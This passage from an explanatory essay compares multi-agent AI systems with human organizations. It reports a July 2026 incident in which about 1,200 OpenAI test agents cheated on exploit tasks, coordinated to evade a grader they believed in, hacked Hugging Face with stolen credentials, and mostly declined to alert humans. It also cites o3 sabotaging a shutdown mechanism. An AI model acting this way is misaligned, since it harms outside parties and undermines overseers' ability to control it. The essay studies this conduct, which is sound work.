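Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, asked when a team is more capable than a single agent. The current version of their study covers 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had about the same total budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Communication within a team therefore used up part of its budget, just as running a headquarters used up some of GM's money.

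The study compares single agents with four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, agents work alone and a program joins their answers together without comparing them. In *centralized* teams, one agent assigns the work and checks what comes back. In *decentralized* teams, the agents debate until they agree, and *hybrid* teams combine a coordinator with some direct contact between the other agents. The results varied widely:

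| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Building items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Agents can easily divide up financial analysis, with one studying regulatory news, another reading company filings and a third examining operations. In the Minecraft tasks, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stones into place and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

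Communication also grows faster than the team. By the study's estimate, a team of n agents takes about

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

turns to finish a task, so doubling a team from 5 to 10 agents roughly triples the number of turns. The largest teams that Kim and colleagues tested had nine agents.

The study's often-quoted error multipliers, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones, are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of how much more often the teams fail. Single agents failed on about 53 percent of tasks on average, and centralized teams failed about as often. Independent teams failed on 63 percent, about 1.2 times the single agents' rate. The multipliers also did not significantly predict a team's success once Kim and colleagues allowed for other measures, such as efficiency.

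A coordinator did reduce some kinds of error. Agents contradicted themselves in 9.1 percent of cases in centralized teams and 16.8 percent in independent teams, and left out a fact they needed in 8.3 percent and 24.1 percent. But too much coordination caused other errors. Agents misunderstood messages or clashed over who was doing what in 1.8 percent of cases in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid ones.

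Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. Their rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 new combinations of model and task, but the evidence for it is weaker than they suggest. Their strictest statistical tests supported the finding that teams tend to do well on tasks that single agents do well, but did not clearly support the claim that extra agents help less on those tasks. Office work is an exception to the rule, since single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time and debating teams still did slightly better. With only six sets of tasks, the effect of a task's difficulty is also hard to separate from the effect of how easily it divides.

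### Reviewers with a veto

In 2025 the computer scientist Mert Cemri and colleagues published a list of 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. They based the list on 150 logs that human experts helped to analyze, and they collected more than 1,600 logs from seven systems. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The models in those systems are now old, but the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software team also failed to check results adequately.

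Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, claim that a company can prevent such failures by giving agents opposing roles. They describe a system of more than 50 specialized agents that they built at their company, Isotopes AI, for financial and other data work. A planner sets out the steps and defines success in advance, and the user approves the plan. Other agents do the work, and critics can veto the result. The critics and the agents they check run on models from different developers, because copies of the same model may miss the same mistakes.

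Such a team may not reach a decision, just as a court that must be unanimous may not. If the critics keep rejecting a piece of work or disagree with one another, the system passes the problem to a person.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report that, in 522 sessions with actual users, the system caught more than 90 percent of errors before users saw them, with an overhead of 38.6 percent. In one example, the system checked nine invoices against a company's recorded expenses. The critic found that the agents had missed some invoice numbers, dates and amounts, and sent the work back until they had extracted them. The system matched eight invoices and correctly marked the ninth as awaiting payment.

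We can't tell from nine invoices how much the rivalry contributed, because a single agent with a list of required fields might have caught the same omissions. The 90 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because the errors that nobody caught are the hardest to count. Another reason for caution is that the researchers were testing their own product. Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that reviewers help. In their experiment, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues summarize, they deliberately put faulty agents into teams. Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 percent of their performance, while two other structures lost 10.5 and 23.7 percent. Adding agents to challenge and inspect the others' work corrected up to 96.4 percent of the errors.

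Mixing different models doesn't always improve a team. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, centralized teams that mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse on web research than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed debating teams did 2 points better. The test didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught.

A critic's decisions also depend on the standard it applies. A critic that checked the finished news recommender against the client's 5 percent limit would have rejected both the team's articles and the single agent's. In the loan task, the client measured success by profit, so a critic that applied only that measure would have approved the predatory plan.

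### What divides identical copies

Teams of language-model agents don't have some of the problems that divide companies, because an agent has no career or budget to protect. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that companies set their workers' incentives through contracts, while the designer of an agent system can set its agents' incentives directly. Conflicting goals should therefore be easier to avoid in an agent team.

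But agents with the same weights did not always act on the same values. Copies of one model objected to a plan when they had broad roles and worked on it without comment when they had narrow ones. An outsider who read only their emails might conclude that they had different goals.

The other three causes of disunity all appeared in Shen and colleagues' teams. Information was divided in the news team, where the agent that wrote the ranking code didn't know what its colleague had written in the documentation. Agents that ignored emails about ethics, or ran the tests and checked nothing else, showed limited attention. Leaving out agents that objected worked as a rule for combining the agents' views, though nobody had chosen it.

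In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) argues that the main burden on an agent team is moving context from one agent to another. Each handoff can lose or distort information, and the recipient has to check it. Liu compared seven ways of organizing agents, using 8,000 simulated tasks and some runs of real agents. Teams that imitated human organizations often did worse when the imitation added handoffs, while teams that kept a shared record did better. Most of this evidence comes from simulations that Liu designed, so it is better evidence that the explanation is consistent than that it is true.

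A developer can copy one agent's whole context to every other agent, which no company can do with its employees. But every agent then has to process all of it, which leaves less of a fixed budget for the work. As in Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, it can be better to leave some agents uninformed. This does not justify the news team's omission, because a line about misinformation in every ticket would have used almost none of the budget.

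In all of these experiments, people decided which agents could communicate and what roles they had. In July 2026, by contrast, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages that nobody had planned for.

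## How about 1,200 AI agents organized themselves in July 2026

OpenAI was testing these agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own closed environment, task and score, and intended them to have no contact with one another. It had also unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

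On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal store of software packages that all the agents used. Others replied, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

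The fullest account of how the agents dealt with one another is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. Most or all of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

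Within hours the agents had found the answers to their tasks by a method that the test forbade. From the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that a grader would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had cheated. Getting past this grader became the group's main project, and the attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI had never set up such a check. The group was united in its mistake, like the shipping company whose offices all underestimated the storm. Most of the agents were copies of one model that had drawn the same conclusion from the same paper, and they passed it on to newcomers as fact.

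### A coordinator without authority

About ten hours after the first message, a newcomer with the same task as the board's founder asked for the founder's notes. The newcomer had a much larger budget, so it could work longer. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer took over.

This successor became the most prominent coordinator. It thought agents were duplicating too much work and decided to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 percent on July 9 to about 5 percent by July 11, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it.

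The successor also tried to keep tasks from overlapping. Early on July 9 it split one project with two other agents and told each which parts to leave alone. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and sorted participants into "lanes."

None of these agents could dismiss another or change its score, whereas a division manager at General Motors could lose his job for ignoring an order. An assignment was therefore more like a suggestion from an agent that seemed well informed. Orders were also a small part of the traffic. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages and asked for something in 19,000, but assigned work, announced plans or told others to wait in only about 3,800, according to METR's automated count.

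Being copies probably made this easier for the agents. Their messages were terse and used abbreviations that a new employee at a company would have had to ask about, but METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to contain too little context. METR suggests that similar models working on similar tasks already shared much of the context they needed.

### Holds, vetoes and signatures

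The agents developed rules for the files and tools they shared. A file could have an *owner*, the only agent supposed to change it. An agent could call a *hold* to ask others to wait, or announce a plan and invite a *veto*.

In one case these rules worked much as they might in a careful office. A file that a team needed disappeared while the file's owner wasn't answering. Another agent had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and uploaded the backup when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent for taking over and said it would hold off on its own changes and keep watch.

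A veto could also limit what the group did to outsiders. One agent had gained access to someone's email account and asked the board for consent to write to a researcher for access to a private data set. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (deceiving people to get access), and the first dropped the idea. The objecting agent was apparently the one that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials.

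Some customs spread because agents copied one another. On July 9 an agent created a mailbox for messages to itself, but nobody used it. Five hours later another agent, which seems not to have known about the first mailbox, made one because the main list had grown too long. A third appeared the next morning, and another agent copied it within about seven minutes. By July 13 mailboxes on the board held more than 19,000 messages. Good management practices rarely spread between Indian textile firms over nine years, but these agents could all read the same list and had no reason to keep a useful method secret.

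Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 an agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and set off an action by mistake. Within about half an hour, a coordinator announced that future go-ahead messages would need a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and signed a total of 429 messages. Signatures let agents check that two messages came from the same agent, but not whether they should obey that agent. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

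### Where coordination broke down

Nothing enforced the rules, and agents broke them. One agent noticed that many others were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway. Another found that someone had overwritten its shared files despite its hold, so a job it had planned would run the wrong program. It suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious. A third announced a risky step, said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, and did so after about 40 seconds without an answer.

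Agents also continued to duplicate work. The founder of the main message board didn't know that agents had started another one in a different place about five hours earlier.

The board also spread mistakes. The agents' computers occasionally reset, and one agent predicted the next reset much too early and persuaded others to hurry their plans to be ready for it. But the group sometimes learned quickly. When an agent volunteered for a test that might end its run and then fell silent, the others concluded within about ten minutes that it was gone and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

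METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But by July 13 the agents hadn't found a general way past the grader they imagined, and METR couldn't tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply, but the drop doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators, because so many ordinary members stopped too. The board remained, and after July 13 a new set of agents rediscovered it and adopted the signatures.

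### Agents that gave up their own chances

Each agent only had to pass its own task, so it had a reason to use what others discovered without contributing anything. Holmström's five consultants would have done that, but METR noticed no free riding. Most agents shared their discoveries even when this didn't help with their own tasks.

Some went further and ran tests that could ruin their own runs. Long-running agents looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to volunteer. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run such a test, then tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had nothing to lose because it had already seen a forbidden answer and would fail anyway, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted in its reasoning that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but decided that fairness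 and the benefit to others mattered more. METR couldn't confirm that it ran the test.

An agent called 49903 proposed a kind of test that several agents near the end of their runs then tried, but it removed the test from its own work minutes before submitting. It had estimated that its version would help in fewer than 5 percent of cases and might spoil its task in more than 20 percent.

Outright refusals were rare. METR describes one agent that judged the activity against Hugging Face malicious and stayed out of it. Another declined to delete or restart the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began joined it, and the rest may have been busy with something else. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and other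 agents were taking part ("peers doing it"). A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

### One goal, similar goals or a trained habit

If the agents had shared the single goal of passing as many tasks as possible, they should have volunteered for tests according to a simple rule. Suppose an agent has a chance q of passing its own task, and a test that would end its run would raise the chance of each of n other agents by d. It should run the test if

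n × d > q.

If the test raises each of 500 other agents' chances of passing by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds half a pass on average, so an agent trying to maximize total passes should volunteer if its own chance is below 50%. An agent that cared only about its own task would not volunteer unless it believed it had no chance of passing, in which case it would lose nothing.

KAM1196A believed that its chance of passing was close to zero, as did most of the volunteers whose reasoning METR quotes. Their sacrifices therefore fit both kinds of agent. A united organization would choose agents with little to lose, but those agents are also the easiest to persuade. There is stronger evidence of concern for others in the agents that still hoped to pass but took smaller risks to gather information that could reach the board only after their own runs had ended. One of them described this as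 altruistic.

The reasons for joining the attack on Hugging Face are also mixed. METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, among them:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared tools or credentials | 66 |
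| Follow an assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, while OpenAI's technical report describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. The difference matters because the solution to one task helps only the agents that have that task, whereas knowledge of the grader would have helped everyone. On OpenAI's reading, the attack looks more like many agents each searching on its own behalf. The labels fit METR's reading better, since understanding the grader was the main motive for about 60 of the 100 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. But METR didn't check these labels closely, and it found the two motives hard to separate.

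The agents may also have cooperated because training had taught them to. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents. During training, some agents left notes in shared places, others used them, and the training process reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to have, rose sharply. An agent with this habit might help whoever asks, even without a shared goal. Some of the agents' reasoning fits this explanation, as when KAM1196A first agreed to its test because it should "obey collective".

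The evidence so far best fits agents that had similar goals and a trained readiness to help. It fits a single shared goal less well, because agents bargained over their own chances and broke one another's holds. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same model a good chance of passing and asking it to give up that chance for others. They could also have agents with opposing goals make the requests, or compare the model with a version trained without collaboration. METR couldn't run such experiments because OpenAI had deactivated the research model, including for its own researchers.

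The existing records might still help. If agents with better chances of passing volunteered less often than the rule implies, that would be evidence against the group having a single goal.

### What the investigators could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. The model made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was describing, and the investigators warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. The stories about vetoes and sacrifices are therefore less certain than the message counts, although the investigators read many messages and parts of the records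 themselves.

The records' coverage is better established. The first set that OpenAI provided contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, but the final set covered the agents that wrote more than 95 percent of the messages in the main period. To check this, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and succeeded with 99.

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. They also acknowledge that, in some judgment calls while drafting, they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

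According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13. METR gives June 26 as the official starting date but reviewed almost nothing from before July 7. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The explanation based on training therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's account, which METR didn't verify.

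### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI's report shows that agents had been leaving one another messages for weeks before the attack. On May 12 an agent in training posted a request for a missing file, and around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

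The agents' traffic then made the store unavailable on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and fixed the weakness it had found, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realize that the agents had a message board or what it meant. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI knew about the earlier boards only in the sense that some of its employees did, much as the shipping company had a storm forecast that reached only one of its ports.

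## How far human organizations are a guide to AI systems made of many copies

OpenAI's agents shared what they learned more widely than its staff shared warnings about the agents. A group of copies may therefore have different weaknesses from a company, and writers on AI disagree about how much we can learn about one by studying the other.

Some think capable systems tend to stay incoherent, and that AI will too. Others think companies are disunited for reasons that don't apply to copies of a model. Still others think unity matters less than it seems, because a divided system can still be powerful and do great harm.

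### Whether smarter systems are less coherent

Many fears about AI assume that a very capable system would pursue its goal single-mindedly. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein asked 14 people with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning to help test this assumption. Four of them listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known people and organizations. Five people, one of whom had also written a list, ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function would explain an entity's behavior and how little the entity undermined itself. Nobody ranked both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis.

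Within each category, including organizations, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called this suggestive rather than definitive. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but differed greatly about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. People may also mistake actions they don't understand for incoherent ones, which would make any intelligent entity look incoherent. Organizations may be more coherent than individuals, he wrote, because their internal rules can direct many people toward one goal.

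The firms in earlier sections don't clearly show the same trend. Texas power companies with large stakes made offers closer to the most profitable ones than companies with small stakes did, and companies misjudged risk less in their larger divisions. Rajan and colleagues found that companies with dissimilar divisions allocated capital worst, which suggests that differences among a company's divisions matter more than the company's ability.

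Sohl-Dickstein then worked on a study that replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that recurs every time, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They called the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose two models each estimate the cost of a bridge many times, and the bridge will really cost $10 million:

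| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | $12 million | $10.1 million |
| Standard deviation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Bias² | 4 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Error | 5 | 1.01 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 99% |

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Even among answers to the same science question, longer ones were less consistent than shorter ones but about equally accurate. Model size had mixed effects. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second pattern was less clear.

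Hägele and colleagues wrote in their summary for general readers that the results suggest future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic objected that the paper's measure of coherence reveals little about a model's goals. One model can be a much better estimator than another and still have almost all of its error counted as incoherent. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A member of the research team replied that the term had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety.

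Football coaches' habit of always kicking from the 2-yard line was almost pure bias, but it came from misjudging the odds, not from having the wrong goal. A good strategy can also require variety, as in the game of watching Cuba for missiles, and a commenter on the critic's post pointed out that the measure would treat such deliberate variation as incoherent.

Another commenter defended the study better, arguing that a very capable system with a wrong goal should know the best way to reach it and so should fail in the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against such a system. But all the tests of bias had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can measure about hidden goals. They also tested instances one at a time, so the results can't show whether a group of instances would work against each other.

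### What copies don't have in common with employees

Kuipers (2012) argued that corporations are already artificial intelligent agents that share the world with people. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* agrees only in a limited sense. It says they most resemble what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, though Bostrom reserves that term for groups far more powerful than any that exist now.

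The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a company staffed entirely by AIs would be a different kind of organization. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people focus too much on how smart each AI will be and too little on the advantages of being digital. Developers can copy AIs, merge them and run more of them as needed.

Copies also have no salaries or careers, the usual source of agency costs, but a developer can create the same conflicts of interest by prompting them with different goals. If two instances share 100 hours of computing time and each is told to make its own client's report as good as possible, each has a reason to claim all 100 hours, even if the last few would add little. General Motors' division managers had a similar reason to hoard parts in 1920.

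Training could also give copies of a model conflicting goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that some goals refer to whoever holds them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it, and an AI trained to be helpful may want to be the one that helps. Two copies with that goal would compete to help the same user.

Arbel and colleagues also cite a sign that copies may care about one another. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, found that in 79 of 100 initial trials OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. This suggests that some models regard the survival of another copy as a partial substitute for their own. The evidence is weak, because small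 changes in wording can alter a model's behavior for many reasons.

Human organizations and groups of AI copies also differ in how they communicate. *The UFAI among us*, an essay that treats corporations as a kind of unfriendly AI, says that they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it poorly. An AI instance has no boss to please and can send its complete notes to every other instance at once, but the other instances still have to read them. If 100 instances each write 2,000 words of notes an hour, each must read 198,000 words an hour to keep up, or 19.8 million words across the group. Shorter messages would reduce the reading, but it would still grow with the square of the group's size, as it would among people.

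The clearest advantage of copies is that they can duplicate skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that human expertise takes years of training and nobody can copy it directly, whereas running another instance of an AI takes only computing power. A firm that could copy its best manager would avoid the shortage of managers that held back the Indian textile mills.

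But copying a manager also copies the manager's mistakes. Suppose the company in the bridge example averages the estimates of 25 instances. This divides the variance by 25 but leaves the bias unchanged. Model B's error drops from 1.01 to 0.05, but Model A's drops only from 5 to 4.04, because all 25 instances overestimate the cost by about the same amount. Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from one model. They also cite evidence that the errors of larger models are becoming more alike, so replacing some of the copies with other models may help less than a company would hope.

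Shared mistakes can also make a group more united, as belief in the imaginary grader did in July 2026. Disagreement causes problems inside a company, but it is also one of the ways a company finds out that it is wrong.

A developer can inspect and change its agents in ways that an employer can't. It can put one agent through the same temptation a thousand times, read everything the agent wrote, and retrain the model that all the copies run on. This should make monitoring much cheaper than it was for Jensen and Meckling's shareholders, but it is less useful for learning an agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues stress that anyone with access can examine a model's weights, but hardly anyone knows what those billions of numbers mean. An agent's goals also depend on its training, its instructions, the user's request and its surroundings, so two instances can behave alike while pursuing different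 goals.

### How many agents a group of copies contains

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A phone assistant starts 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and the copies consult models from several other companies. Three months later, federal agents tell the owner that his network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can say which AI made the decision or how many took part.

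They propose counting agents by their goals instead of their weights, so that a collection of instances is one agent if it acts to bring about one fairly coherent set of goals. They compare this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as one.

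By this standard, a thousand copies of a model could be one agent or a thousand. Copies that each want their own client's report to be the best are separate agents, even though their weights are identical. Instances of different models that would each give up their own task for the sake of the project are close to a single agent. The test is hard to apply, because instances may exist for only a few minutes and an observer has to infer their goals from what they do.

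To avoid counting every instance, Arbel and colleagues suggest a new legal form, a company that people own and AIs run. They predict that incentives and competition would make each company coherent. Whatever their goals, its AI managers would need money and computing power, so they would give authority only to agents that shared those goals. Companies that chose agents badly would waste resources and close.

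Owners of ordinary companies have the same reason to choose their managers carefully, but some disunited companies have survived for decades. The prediction is more plausible for companies that can copy their staff. In the earlier bakery example, the better bakeries needed about 12 years to win half the market. They would need a little over three years if they could double their output every year relative to the others.

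That speed would help only if the losing companies lost because they were incoherent. A company whose agents disagree but cost very little to run could outlast a united company with higher costs. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect that some lower-level agents won't share the managers' goals, and they rely on those agents having less power.

### Harm without a shared goal

A divided system can still be much stronger than a united one. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. Suppose a start-up has 10 units of capability and directs 90 percent of them at one goal, while a giant company has 1,000 units and directs 20 percent. The start-up applies 9 units to its goal and the giant applies 200. One commenter on the critique of Hägele and colleagues made the same point about Google, which he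 thought was far more capable, though less coherent, than when it had fewer than ten employees.

The formula also leaves out the giant's other 800 units, which serve other ends or work against one another. People outside the company may have to live with the results.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how harm could arise on a much larger scale without any AI seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the American economy, and most consumers have money to spend because somebody needs their work. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, companies could sell mainly to one another, and a state that taxed AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

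Companies might bring this about even if nobody wants it. Suppose human supervision adds 3 percent to a company's costs in an industry where profits are 2 percent of sales. A company that keeps its supervisors while its rivals dismiss theirs will lose money. Every owner might prefer that all the companies kept human supervisors, but none can afford to be the only one that does, so the industry ends up in the same position as Holmström's five consultants.

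The change might also be hard to notice, because people could grow richer as they lost influence. Suppose people control 90 percent of an economy's spending and AI-run companies control the rest. If people's spending grows by 2 percent a year and the companies' by 20 percent, after 20 years people will spend about 49 percent more but control only about 26 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a more extreme case, they think AI companies could outbid people for land and energy until some people couldn't afford necessities.

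Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagined automated corporations running an economy like a strategy game, in which players mine resources to build weapons, then use the weapons to conquer territory with more resources. Its author admitted that he had probably gone too far. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI risks, describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. Training each AI to do what its owner wants would not prevent this, since the owners' separate wishes contribute to the loss of control.

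Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace anyone who resists handing decisions to AI, but the record of human organizations gives some reason to doubt that this would happen quickly. Indian mills survived with much lower productivity than they could have had, and companies with market power kept outdated hurdle rates for twenty years. Firms like these could presumably afford to keep human supervisors too. The pressure to hand over decisions would be strongest where margins are thin and rivals can copy what works, and AI makes copying easier.

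Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the conflict and political organization that a loss of jobs and influence would provoke. He notes that people act on what they expect, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money, so fear of AI could change the course of AI well before the technology made people unnecessary. He doesn't claim that this would be safe. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that the expectation of advanced AI might cause.

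He is right that opposition deserves a larger place in these scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Neither side can yet estimate how strong the resistance would be. The resistance would also have to work through parties, unions and parliaments, which are composite agents with problems of their own. A majority might want to slow the replacement of workers and still vote down every way of doing it, as the House of Commons did with Brexit in 2019.
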